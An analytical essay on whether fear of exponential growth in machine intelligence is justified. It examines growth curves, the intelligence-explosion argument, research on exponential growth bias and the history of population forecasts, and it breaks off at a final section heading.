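# Why exponential growth in machine intelligence feels threatening, and whether the fear follows the evidence

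## What exponential growth in machine intelligence means, and what people fear in it

A quantity grows exponentially when its rate of growth is proportional to its current size, so that it doubles in a constant time. Money at compound interest grows this way, and so does a population whose birth rate exceeds its death rate by a constant amount. Since the late 1950s, various mathematicians, inventors and technology executives have argued that machine intelligence also grows exponentially, or will once machines take over improving machines. Many people find this prospect frightening, often because of the pace. Even if today's systems look manageable, a system ten doublings further on may not.

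Whether the fear is reasonable depends partly on whether machine intelligence is growing exponentially, which in turn depends on what that means. Exponential growth can be slow, although people often misuse "exponential" to mean "very fast". A savings account at 1% interest grows exponentially and takes about 70 years to double.

### Four growth curves

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, so its doubling time stays constant. Logistic growth starts out exponential, then slows and levels off at a limit. Hyperbolic growth has a doubling time that keeps shrinking, and its formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

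One equation, common in economics, gives three of the four growth curves. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) writes the speed of growth as kA^r, where A is the size of the quantity and k is a constant. If r is 0, size makes no difference and growth is linear. If r is 1, growth is exponential, and if r is above 1, it is hyperbolic. The logistic curve needs an extra term, which makes its speed kA − kA²/K. That term hardly matters while A is small, but it stops growth when A reaches the limit K.

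In the table below, every quantity starts at 1. The linear one gains 1 a year, and the exponential one doubles every year. The logistic one initially grows at the same rate as the exponential one but has a limit of 1,000. The hyperbolic one takes eight years to double the first time, four the second, then two, then one.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
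| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 15.8 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 60.2 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | 204 | 2 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 506 | 2.7 |
| 12 | 13 | 4,096 | 804 | 4 |
| 15 | 16 | 32,768 | 970 | 16 |
| 16 | 17 | 65,536 | 985 | no finite value |

At year 4 the logistic quantity is 1.5% behind the exponential one. Anyone who had measured it up to then, with ordinary measurement error, could not have told which curve it was on. They could not have worked out the limit either, because raising it from 1,000 to 10,000 would only change the value at year 4 from 15.76 to 15.98. By year 10 the logistic quantity is half the size of the exponential one and the difference is obvious, but by then most of the growth is over. Ord points out more generally that an exponential is often a good model for the start of a compounding process that later turns out to be an S-curve.

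The hyperbolic column trails the others for years, catches up with the linear column at year 15, and has passed every finite number by year 16. Slow growth so far therefore doesn't rule out hyperbolic growth, and steep growth isn't evidence for it. Nobody expects a real process to reach infinity, because something stops it first. Growth can also be faster than every exponential and still never reach infinity. Ord's example is doubly exponential growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially.

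The point where an exponential curve seems to shoot upwards also causes a lot of confusion. Its position depends on where the chart ends, and nothing special happens to the quantity there. The same curve looks flat until about year 12 on a chart that ends at year 16, but only until about year 4 on a chart that ends at year 8.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good (1959) gave an early account of the central idea in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. He argued that a machine good enough at design could start designing an even better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. People would no longer need to work. He thought the machines' handling of the problem would determine whether the outcome was Utopia or extermination.

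Later writers cite the version in Good (1966), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, and usually date it to 1965. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good opens the paper by claiming that the survival of man depends on the *early* construction of an ultraintelligent machine, so he did not offer this argument as a reason to stop.

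The argument alone does not settle which of the four curves growth would follow. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restates it as a chain in which each system creates a successor that is more intelligent by at least some minimum step. If every generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last and takes equally long to build, growth is exponential. If the machines also get faster, and so finish their successors sooner, the doubling time shrinks. Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and credits the idea to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that the researchers are themselves programs running on the new computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and the whole infinite series fits into four years. This growth is hyperbolic and has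 a mathematical singularity, a point at which the formula gives no finite value. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge applied the word to machine intelligence in 1983, and many people now use it for any technological change too fast to follow.

The argument for exponential growth depends on each gain in intelligence bringing a proportionate gain in the ability to design smarter machines, and critics dispute that it would.

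### The missing unit

Population can be counted in people and money in dollars, but intelligence has no natural unit, so it is unclear what it would mean for one machine to be 10% more intelligent than another. Ord distinguishes two problems. First, researchers do not agree on what intelligence is. Some identify it with the range of tasks a system can do, others with how efficiently it learns new ones. Second, even if everyone agreed on a ranking of all AI systems from least to most intelligent, they would still have no agreed way to measure how much more intelligent one system is than another.

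Chess shows why the second gap matters. A 400-point lead in Elo rating corresponds to odds of about ten to one. If a program gained 400 points every decade, its rating would grow linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent would grow exponentially, multiplying by ten each decade. Both descriptions are correct because Elo is the logarithm of the underlying strength, and a logarithm turns any exponential curve into a straight line. Chalmers admits that Good's argument also depends on the choice of scale, since for almost any measure of intelligence on which it succeeds, there is a rescaled measure on which it fails. He therefore accepts only measures that fit our intuitions about intelligence reasonably well. He adds that the argument does not need the concept of intelligence, as long as some ability, such as programming, can be used to improve itself and other abilities that people care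 about improve with it.

Some claims hold up better than others when the scale changes. Ord points out that the logarithm of a quantity that grows without bound also grows without bound, so a curve that runs to infinity by a certain date still does so on a logarithmic scale. Exponential growth, however, becomes linear on that scale. Rankings stay the same, since a program that beats the world champion ranks above him on every scale. A person can therefore fear that machines will overtake people without relying on a growth curve.

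Any claim about exponential growth in machine intelligence is therefore a claim about a proxy. Computing power can be measured in calculations per second, but it is at most one ingredient of intelligence. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, usually give scores as percentages. These scores cannot exceed 100, so their growth must eventually level off, even if the ability being tested keeps improving.

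Task length has become a popular third choice. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, publishes a time horizon for each model, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The time horizon has no upper limit in principle. Ord compares it to mean time between failures in engineering. If a machine's failure rate falls from one in 100 attempts to one in 1,000, its reliability rises by less than a percentage point, but its average run between failures becomes ten times longer. He argues that an infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kind of task tested, and that a system could achieve this but still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

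### Kurzweil's extrapolation from computing power

Intelligence has no unit, so the inventor Ray Kurzweil measured computing power instead. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) plots how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, for 49 machines from across the twentieth century. The figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote, so growth was faster than exponential. He then estimated that a human brain performs 20 million billion calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. He projected that $1,000 would buy that capacity around 2023, and the capacity of all human brains together around 2049.

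Kurzweil anticipated the logistic objection. He agreed that any single technology, such as the flat silicon chip, follows an S-curve. But he argued that when one technology nears its limit, another takes over, and the successive S-curves add up to continued exponential growth. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his later, bolder forecasts that an AI will be able to do everything a human can by 2029, and that merging with machines will increase human intelligence a billionfold by 2045.

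One objection is that growth in hardware does not amount to growth in intelligence. Kurzweil conceded that hardware capacity is "necessary but not sufficient", and expected the software to come largely from copying the design of the brain. Chalmers thought software was the bigger bottleneck and hardware trends were a poor basis for predicting dates. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises the computer scientist Toby Walsh's version of the objection, that however fast a dog thinks, it will never beat a decent human at chess. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) also distinguishes speed from intelligence, and asks whether the inhabitants of a simulated world would notice if everything in it sped up uniformly.

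The dog example is a good argument against treating speed and intelligence as the same thing, but a weaker one against the idea that speed helps produce intelligence. Cheaper computing lets developers train larger models for the same money, as Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, an explainer for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. But a yearly doubling of computing power does not imply a yearly doubling of ability, even if we could define a doubling of ability.

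Sources differ even on the rate of hardware growth. Hastings-Woodhouse describes Moore's law, the trend in the number of transistors on a chip, as a doubling every year that has held since 1965. Kurzweil reports that Gordon Moore's own figure in the 1970s was 24 months. Over ten years, the number of transistors would grow 1,024-fold at the first rate and 32-fold at the second.

People who build AI systems also use such loose language. In the blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Sam Altman, later the head of OpenAI, called the progress of machine intelligence a "double exponential function" and warned that it might look slow and then suddenly "go vertical". A double exponential curve can look vertical on a graph, but it never is. Altman's worry that things could get out of control very quickly doesn't depend on this, since progress would only have to be faster than people's ability to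 respond.

### Realistic and symbolic threat

People who fear that machine intelligence will get out of control may fear different kinds of harm. Intergroup threat theory, which grew out of the social psychologists Walter Stephan and Cookie White Stephan's work on hostility between human groups, distinguishes realistic threats, which are to jobs, safety or resources, from symbolic threats, which are to identity, values or standing.

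Most of the threats Hastings-Woodhouse lists are realistic ones: new viruses, attacks on infrastructure, safeguards that a sudden jump in capability makes useless, and, in the worst case, human extinction. By 2001, Kurzweil had reported the symbolic kind in people who wanted to remain "unenhanced" and still keep their place at the top of the intellectual food chain. A person can feel one kind of threat without the other. A translator may lose her clients to a machine, or she may keep them all and still feel that a skill she spent twenty years learning no longer counts for much.

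The doubling time matters a great deal if the danger is to jobs or lives, because it determines how long people have to prepare. If the threat is to people's standing, the harm comes from being overtaken, and how fast machines improve afterwards matters less. Applying the theory to AI stretches it, since software is not obviously a rival group and people can fear a machine as they fear a flood.

### Three proposed sources of the alarm

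One explanation for the alarm is that people have poor intuition about doubling, which they often try to correct by comparing AI with population growth or an epidemic. The best-known error is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how large an exponentially growing quantity will become. Another explanation is that people are anxious about being overtaken, either by the machine or by a competitor who owns a better one. This anxiety draws on social comparison, the habit of judging one's own ability or standing by that of others.

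The remaining candidate is caution about extremes, which covers three separate habits. People avoid extreme options, as when a diner picks the middle-priced wine. They doubt extreme claims, such as forecasts that sound too wild to believe. They also guard against extreme outcomes, for example by insuring their houses. These habits can conflict, so the same person may think an intelligence explosion is far-fetched and still want precautions against it.

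### When a feeling tracks the evidence

A feeling tracks the evidence if it is about the right thing, rises and falls with the evidence, and is in proportion to it. Suppose a family lives beside a river and it is raining heavily. Their fear is about the right thing if they are afraid of water coming through the door, but not if they are really upset by the noise on the roof. It rises and falls with the evidence if it grows when the river gauge climbs and eases when the gauge drops. It is in proportion if it matches what they could lose and how likely they are to lose it. If there is a modest chance of a wet floor, carrying the carpets upstairs is proportionate, but selling the house that night is an overreaction. Going to bed with the water at the step would show too little fear.

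Fear of how fast something is changing can pass this test. If a river is 40 centimetres below a family's doorstep and rising by 10 centimetres an hour, it has not harmed them yet, but they are right to worry because at that rate it will reach the doorstep in four hours. They can work this out because they have a gauge marked in centimetres, whereas people who worry about the pace of AI have to rely on the proxies.

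A fear that fails the test may still be correct. Suppose the father is afraid only because he dreamt of a flood. His fear isn't based on evidence, but the river may still flood. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from. If alarm about AI turned out to come from bad arithmetic or hurt pride, it would be poor evidence of danger, but whether AI is dangerous would remain an open question.

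## How people misjudge doubling

Psychologists have studied people's intuition about doubling since the 1970s, often by asking about pollution or savings. In an early experiment, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed people an index of pollution that multiplied by about 2.7 every year from 1970, and asked them to guess its value in 1979. Continuing the pattern gives about 22,000, but ninety percent of the participants guessed less than half of that.

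Meikle applied this finding to AI in *Unaware or Unaccepting* (2018), a doctoral dissertation in business administration. He and the chair of his doctoral committee, Bonner, followed it with a six-page paper, *Unaware and Unaccepting* (2024). In the dissertation, Meikle claims that exponential growth bias leads people to underestimate how far AI has come and how fast it will improve. He also claims that motivated reasoning, or judging evidence to reach a preferred conclusion, then leads them to reject whatever consequences they dislike. If both claims are right, people are too calm about AI.

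### How large the error is

Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, describe the error with a formula. If a quantity grows as e^(bx), where x is the number of years and b is the growth rate, it is multiplied by e^b each year. People extrapolate as if it were multiplied each year by αe^(βb), where α is 1 or slightly more and β is typically below 0.2.

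Suppose b is 1, α is 1 and β is 0.2. The quantity multiplies by 2.7 a year, but people guess as if it multiplied by only 1.2. Over five years it grows 148-fold, while their guesses grow 2.7-fold. People behave as if the doubling time were five times as long as it is, and a smaller β makes the error larger. As the paper's title says, a longer run of data doesn't help.

The legal scholar Hanjo Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 study "seriously flawed" and objects that researchers increasingly cite it. He also takes it as a reminder that experienced researchers easily underestimate exponential growth themselves. But other experiments have found the same bias. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. They extended straight lines accurately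 but underestimated exponential curves when the data were noisy. In an experiment by McKenzie and Liersch (2011), in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth*, most participants expected 40 years of savings to grow linearly. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* reports that people made much the same mistake about coronavirus cases in March 2020.

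The size of the error depends a lot on how the numbers are presented. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar (1977) inverted the series so that the numbers shrank instead of growing. For computing power, this would mean giving the price of a calculation instead of the number of calculations a dollar buys. Inverting the series made the error considerably smaller, and about a quarter of the people who saw numbers rather than graphs gave the correct answer. Ciccione and colleagues found that logarithmic scales and mathematical knowledge also helped.

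People also judge exponential growth better when it is stated as a doubling time instead of a growth rate, as Schonger and Sele (2020) found in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*. For example, "doubles every eight days" is easier to judge than "grows by 9% a day", though both describe the same growth. Knowing about the bias did not protect people from it.

### A dollar at 10%

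Meikle asked 455 Americans his own version of the savings question. He recruited them, like the participants in his other studies, through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person imagined depositing $1 at one of six yearly growth rates and guessed how much it would be worth after 20 and 40 years, without a calculator or scratch paper.

At 10% the dollar becomes $1.10 after one year and $1.21 after two, because the second year's interest includes a cent on the first year's interest. After 20 years it is worth 1.1^20, or $6.73. Someone who forgets about interest on interest adds ten cents every year and arrives at $3. That guess is $3.73 too low, the same as the median error Meikle found. This match doesn't show that the typical participant calculated simple interest, because it disappears at 40 years. The right answer is then $45.26, and simple interest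 gives $5, which is $40.26 too low. The median error was $33.26, which corresponds to a guess of $12.

The table gives Meikle's results for the four lower growth rates.

| Yearly growth | Value after 20 years | Median error | Guessed too low | Value after 40 years | Median error | Guessed too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6.73 | $3.73 | 61.0% | $45.26 | $33.26 | 79.2% |
| 25% | $86.74 | $66 | 79.5% | $7,523 | $7,473 | 87.7% |
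| 50% | $3,325 | $3,285 | 97.6% | $11.06 million | $11.06 million | 100% |
| 100% | $1.05 million | $1.03 million | 92.3% | $1.10 trillion | $1.10 trillion | 94.9% |

At growth rates of 250% and 500%, between 94% and 99% of participants guessed too low. The bias was much weaker for slow growth over a short period. At a 10% growth rate over 20 years, 61% guessed too low, a result just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053).

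Meikle predicted that people would become less accurate as the growth rate and the time span increased, and he counts the rising errors as support. Errors in dollars would have risen anyway, because the right answers did. A person who always guesses half the right answer is wrong by $3.36 at 10% over 20 years, and by more than half a million dollars at 100% over the same period. Measuring errors as a proportion of the right answer is fairer, and still supports his prediction. Over 40 years, the median errors correspond to guesses of about $12 when the answer was $45, about $50 when it was $7,523, and about $135 when it was $11 million.

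Computing power that doubles every two years, the rate Meikle cites, grows by 41% a year. The closest rate in the table is 50%, and almost everyone guessed too low at that rate. So if people formed their expectations of AI by mentally extending a curve like that of computing power, they would guess far below it.

### What people thought machines could do

Nobody gives the public a growth rate for machine intelligence to compound, so Meikle also asked people about AI directly. In September 2017, 213 people guessed when machines would be able to do each of 12 tasks, or when they had first done it. He thought machines had already done four of the tasks.

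| Task | Year Meikle gives | Median guess | Answered "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat a human at matching images | 2015 | 2020 | 10% |
| Identify types of cancer in patients | 2016 | 2030 | 15% |
| Beat a professional at poker | 2017 | 2020 | 7% |
| Scan legal documents for errors | 2017 | 2020 | 5% |

It was debatable at the time whether machines could do four more tasks: producing music, news articles, translations and computer programs that people would take for human work. The median guess for when machines would manage this was 2025 for translations and 2030 for the rest, and 30% thought machines would never produce such music. Machines clearly could not yet do the remaining four tasks. More than half of participants thought a machine would never write a blockbuster screenplay, and 73% thought one would never found a religion.

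This is decent evidence that people hadn't kept up with the news, but poor evidence that growth bias was the reason. Libratus, the poker program, had beaten four professionals earlier that same year, and someone could have missed that news without misjudging exponential growth. Some of the milestones are also less clear-cut than they look. For the cancer task, Meikle relies on a television report about IBM's Watson, which had recommended the same treatments as doctors in 99% of cases. Choosing a treatment for patients already diagnosed with cancer is a different task from identifying the cancer.

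Meikle's theory did worse on questions about the future. He asked 388 people the same questions that earlier researchers had put to AI experts, and predicted that the public would give later dates than the experts had. One group estimated when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The other estimated when a machine would pass a Turing test, meaning that a questioner could exchange typed messages with it for an hour and not be able to tell it from a human.

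| | Public, 50% chance | Experts, 50% chance | Public, 90% chance | Experts, 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most human professions | 2040 | 2045 | 2055 | 2075 |
| Hour-long Turing test | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2075 |

The public expected both milestones sooner than the experts did, and Meikle says plainly that this contradicted his prediction. He had no access to the experts' individual answers, so he could not test whether the differences were larger than chance would explain. The expert surveys were four to eight years older than his and small, with 170 respondents in one and 21 in the other. He suggests that experts may be too pessimistic because they know the obstacles, or too optimistic because they are working on the problem. If experts' forecasts are unreliable, the comparison could not have shown that the public underestimates AI, even if the result had matched his prediction.

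Meikle's example of self-driving cars has the same weakness. He asked 100 people when such cars would drive 90% of the miles travelled in the United States, and their median answer was 2055. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, told him 2025 or 2030, and described himself as more pessimistic than most experts. Meikle presents the gap as a sign that ordinary people will be surprised. But when 2025 ended, people were still driving nearly all of those miles, so on this question the public's caution has held up better so far than the experts' optimism.

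Almost everyone underestimates compound growth when given a rate, but that doesn't mean they underestimate AI for the same reason, or that they will keep underestimating it. A person may get a date for human-level AI from films, news reports or something Elon Musk said, without extrapolating from a growth rate.

### Rejecting unwelcome conclusions

Meikle's other three studies are about motivated reasoning. In the most inventive, Meikle asked 802 people to choose how intelligent computers were compared with humans, and how fast computers were becoming more intelligent, from 1% to 250% a year. Meikle then calculated what their two answers implied after 50 years and asked how much they agreed with the result, on a scale from 1 to 7. For example, a participant who said that humans were 1,000 times more intelligent than computers and that computers improved by 50% a year would have to consider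 the statement that in 50 years computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. Other participants answered the same questions about chimpanzees instead of humans.

People agreed slightly less when the question was about humans than when it was about chimpanzees, with averages of 4.29 and 4.54. This would be expected if they disliked the thought of being overtaken. If they simply found such large numbers hard to believe, the species should make no difference. The gap was wider among the 318 people who had chosen growth of 50% a year or more, whose averages were 4.31 for humans and 4.89 for chimpanzees. This subgroup matters more because slow growth often leads to nothing unwelcome. At 1% a year, a computer that starts out 1,000 times less intelligent than a human is still about 600 times less intelligent after 50 years.

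The average response was above 4, on the "agree" side of the scale, although Meikle describes people as accepting the premises and rejecting the conclusion. Something other than hurt pride could also explain the difference. Participants chose their own starting points, and more of them may have thought that computers were already ahead of chimpanzees, which would have left them with less to accept. Since intelligence has no unit, it is also unclear what participants agreed to. Meikle concedes that they may not have thought of computers and living creatures as sharing one scale.

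Another 639 people read four forecasts in a neutral, pleasant or unpleasant version. The neutral version of one forecast was that by 2060 machines would be able to do most tasks humans could do at the time of the study. In the pleasant version, this gave people the freedom to pursue their passions, and in the unpleasant version, it created mass unemployment. Average agreement was 4.16 for the neutral forecasts, 4.15 for the pleasant and 3.66 for the unpleasant.

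Unpleasant consequences made people more sceptical, but pleasant ones did not make them more credulous. Some of the scepticism may have been reasonable, because every added consequence is another thing that has to come true, and the unpleasant additions were sometimes bolder. For example, the pleasant version said that passengers could sleep or watch films if all cars drove themselves, which follows almost automatically. The unpleasant version said that the law would forbid people to drive, which does not follow.

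The last study, with 909 people, was designed to combine the two biases. Participants read that machines would soon help with, or replace humans in, 50,000 of the 125 million US jobs, and that this number would rise by 50,000, by 10% or by 50% each year. They then rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they agreed that machines would help with, or take over, essentially all jobs by a certain year. Agreement averaged 4.09 when machines helped and brought prosperity, and 3.48 when they replaced people and brought poverty. This difference is the largest effect of the three studies, though it is only 0.6 points.

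People also agreed less when growth was faster, and Meikle counts this as support for his theory. But faster growth was also paired with an earlier date: 4516 for the steady addition of 50,000 jobs, 2101 for 10% growth and 2055 for 50% growth. Almost any forecast is easier to believe when it has longer to come true, so this result is weak evidence of growth bias.

The date for 50% growth also seems to be wrong. At that rate, 50,000 jobs would become 125 million in just under 20 years, or by about 2038, but participants saw a date 17 years later. Even with the extra time, they agreed with this forecast least.

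Meikle's main prediction in this study was that unwelcome consequences would make growth bias worse, but the data did not support it (p = 0.28). He suggests that the effect might have appeared in a larger sample. That is possible, but 909 people is a fair number, and until someone finds the effect there is no reason to think that the two biases strengthen each other.

### The 2024 paper

The paper with Bonner kept the dissertation's two main claims and apparently dropped much of the rest. The paper contains two experiments with several hundred Americans, according to an April 2024 University of Kansas press release, *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*. One finding is that people reject the unwelcome results of rapid progress even when they predicted the growth rate themselves, which is the idea behind the study of humans and chimpanzees. The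 release also quotes a question about how positive people would feel if AI equalled human intelligence in 20 years. That question is not in any of the six studies, so at least some of the material is probably new. The release does not mention the comparison with experts, the result that fits the theory least.

The press release also quotes Meikle's favourite illustration, a choice between a billion dollars and a penny doubled 64 times. Most people would take the billion, he says, but the penny becomes "more than 184 billion dollars". The correct figure is about 184 quadrillion dollars, a million times as much. A penny reaches about $176 billion after only 44 doublings, so the quoted figure leaves out the effect of the last 20. Whether Meikle or the press officer made the error, it demonstrates the bias well, because "184 billion" already sounds so large that few people would think to check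 it.

### Too little alarm, then surprise

If growth in AI is dangerous, people who underestimate the growth will also underestimate the danger. Meikle worries that managers and governments will start preparing too late. He imagines a self-driving car that is 34% as capable as a human driver. Someone thinking linearly would see most of the progress still ahead, even though exponential growth would leave the car only one tripling away from matching the driver. If the danger is real, people who make this mistake would fear the right thing, but less than the evidence warrants.

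People who underestimate exponential growth are surprised later, and they can be surprised repeatedly. Suppose a quantity doubles every year and a person behaves as if it doubled every five years, as in the formula from the 1970s. She expects growth of about 15% in the coming year and sees 100%. If she then updates her idea of the present size but not of the growth rate, she will be just as surprised every year after that. She probably won't expect to be wrong, either. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer, 2019) found that people in an experiment that paid for accuracy strongly overestimated the accuracy of their guesses about exponential growth.

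She may only be realizing what she could have calculated years earlier, but her alarm may look like panic to others because it comes suddenly, when nothing unusual has happened to the growth rate. People who have underestimated growth several times may also overcorrect and start expecting too much. Meikle's studies can't show whether they do, because participants in each study answered questions only once. He says researchers would need to compare people's predictions with what later happens.

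The participants also had little reason to think hard. They earned between 10 and 30 cents, and the savings question told them not to calculate. People with something at stake can work out the numbers. Meikle recounts that in 1990 biochemists gave themselves 15 years to read the whole human genome, though they had read only one ten-thousandth of it in the previous year. At that pace the job would have taken thousands of years, but they counted on exponential growth in computing speed and finished in 13 years. A bias that appears in quick guesses may therefore not affect the people who make the important decisions about AI, though it probably affects many of the voters and customers they answer to.

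The larger assumption is that AI grows exponentially. Meikle infers this mostly from the growth of computing power, which is only a proxy. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) points out that most or all exponential growth in the real world happens under some limit, so a logistic curve may be a better model for the long run. People who guess low may be expecting such a limit. Their guess counts as an error in a laboratory question about compound interest, because the question rules limits out, but it may be the better forecast outside the laboratory. For example, 800 would have been an almost perfect guess for year 12 of the logistic curve in the table of growth curves.

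Excessive fear therefore needs some other cause. Motivated reasoning of the kind Meikle studied doesn't explain it, since it also makes people doubt bad news. Someone who is too afraid must expect more growth than there will be, or more harm from it, and exponential growth bias produces neither. Learning to correct for the bias might make people expect too much growth, if they learn to keep doubling and forget to ask what would stop it. The penny also illustrates this, because 184 quadrillion dollars is far more than all the world's wealth, so whoever was paying would have run out of money long before the 64th doubling.

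## The population comparison, from Malthus to 13 November 2026

In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), the English economist Thomas Robert Malthus argued that population multiplies unless something checks it, whereas the food supply grows only by addition. He supposed that an unchecked population would double every 25 years, and that farmers could at best add the same amount of food every 25 years. On these assumptions, after three centuries there would be 4,096 times as many people and 13 times as much food, the same figures as in year 12 of the table of growth curves.

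Malthus expected population growth to stop before that point. The blog post *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* summarises his argument that population soon approaches the limits of its resources, most people become poor, and their poverty then stops further growth. Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, lists famine, pestilence and war as the forces he thought would keep people and food in balance. He therefore predicted lasting poverty rather than a sudden collapse.

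The world had about a billion people in 1800 and has about 8.3 billion now. Doubling every 25 years would have taken it past 500 billion. Food supply grew faster than population, and Hektoen International concludes that Malthus underestimated human inventiveness. He reasoned correctly that exponential growth eventually overtakes linear growth, but food supply did not grow linearly.

Fear of the pace of AI often follows the same reasoning as the population argument. People think machines' abilities grow exponentially while laws, safeguards and human skills grow only linearly. Whether AI will outpace them depends on both rates, so measuring only how fast AI improves checks half of the argument.

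### Ehrlich's famine and Simon's bet

The biologist Paul Ehrlich revived Malthus's argument in *The Population Bomb* (1968). "The battle to feed all of humanity is over," he wrote, as quoted in Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026). He expected hundreds of millions of people to starve in the 1970s and 1980s despite any emergency programmes.

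Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and elsewhere did kill people in those decades, but the deaths were in the millions. Meanwhile, the new crops and methods of the "Green Revolution" let farmers grow much more food on the same land.

The economist Julian Simon thought, contrary to Ehrlich, that population growth would help make resources less scarce. When something becomes scarce, its price rises, which rewards people for finding more of it or inventing a substitute, and a larger population has more people who might do that. In 1980 Simon bet Ehrlich and two colleagues that raw materials would get cheaper. Ehrlich's side chose $200 worth each of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the basket cost more in 1990 after inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich's side would. World population grew by about 800 million over the decade, but the basket lost more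 than half its value, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

Simon's win depended a lot on which decade the bet covered. Metal prices swing with the world economy, and in 1980 they were unusually high. Economists who later tested the same bet over other ten-year periods since 1900 found that Ehrlich would have won more often than not. The bet is also weak evidence about famine, because tungsten can become more expensive while everyone has enough to eat. Ehrlich's forecast failed because the mass starvation he predicted never came, and winning the bet wouldn't have changed that.

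In 2009 Ehrlich and his wife Anne wrote that the book's most serious flaw may have been too much optimism. They had newer dangers in mind, such as climate change, so they were not simply ignoring the evidence. But someone whose fear follows the evidence should become at least somewhat less afraid of famine after two decades without the predicted one.

### How to derive an infinite population

Eight years before Ehrlich's book, three researchers at the University of Illinois calculated that the human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026 (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960, *Doomsday*). They agreed with the optimists that technology would keep feeding everyone, but they expected people to run out of room and predicted that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death."

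The Illinois researchers started from the equation for exponential growth, in which a population *N* grows at a speed of *aN* and the rate *a*, births minus deaths per person, stays constant. For fruit flies in a milk bottle, *a* falls as the bottle fills up, because the flies compete for food, and the result is a logistic curve. The researchers argued that people differ from flies because they can communicate and form coalitions. A larger population can organise better against hunger and disease, so *a* might rise with *N*.

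In the simplest version a is proportional to N, say a = cN, and the speed of growth becomes cN². In Ord's notation r is 2, which makes the growth hyperbolic. To see why it reaches infinity, it helps to follow 1/N, each person's share of the world. By the chain rule, 1/N changes at a speed of −(1/N²) × cN², which is just −c. Everybody's share therefore shrinks by the same amount every year, and anything that does so hits zero on a definite date. If that date is T, then 1/N = c(T − t), and so

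N = K / (T − t), where K = 1/c.

Under exponential growth, the share would halve again and again without ever reaching zero.

Under the formula, each doubling takes half of the time that remains. With 100 years to go, the population is K/100. By the time 50 years remain, it has doubled to K/50. The next doubling takes 25 years and the one after that 12½.

Von Foerster and colleagues fitted this curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. They estimated the exponent from the data instead of assuming that growth goes with the square of population, and got about 2.01. K was 179 billion, and T was 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7%. On these figures, each person had about five hectares of land in 1960 and was losing roughly 750 square metres a year. At that rate, none would be left after about 67 years.

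The table compares their formula, worked out for the start of each year, with the approximate number of people there really were.

| Year | Formula | Actual population | Doubling time in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 0.8 billion | 1 billion | 114 years |
| 1927 | 1.9 billion | 2 billion | 50 years |
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3 billion | 34 years |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5 billion | 20 years |
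| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion | 3.5 years |
| 2025 | 96 billion | 8.2 billion | 11 months |
| 2026 | 205 billion | 8.3 billion | 5 months |

The policy scholar Roger Pielke makes a similar comparison in *Doomsday Friday* (Pielke, 2026), a comment published on 13 November 2026. He gives "more than 200 billion" as the forecast for that day, but that is the figure for the start of the year. The formula gives no finite number for 13 November.

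The exact date was partly a joke. The decimal .87 does fall in mid-November, but the margin of error stretched from 2021 to 2032, and 13 November was the birthday of von Foerster, who had trained as a magician. MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, draws on von Foerster's private papers, which show that the authors first planned to write that humanity would "choke" to death. They also show that von Foerster wrote a withering reply to a letter about the article, then hurriedly revised it when he learned that the letter was a joke.

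People with a product to sell or a case to argue still took the article seriously. A chemical industry witness cited it to a Canadian parliamentary committee in 1963 as a reason to use pesticides, according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026). In 1971 it appeared in a US Supreme Court abortion case as evidence that the government had no compelling reason to want more people.

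### An impossible forecast that worked for thirty years

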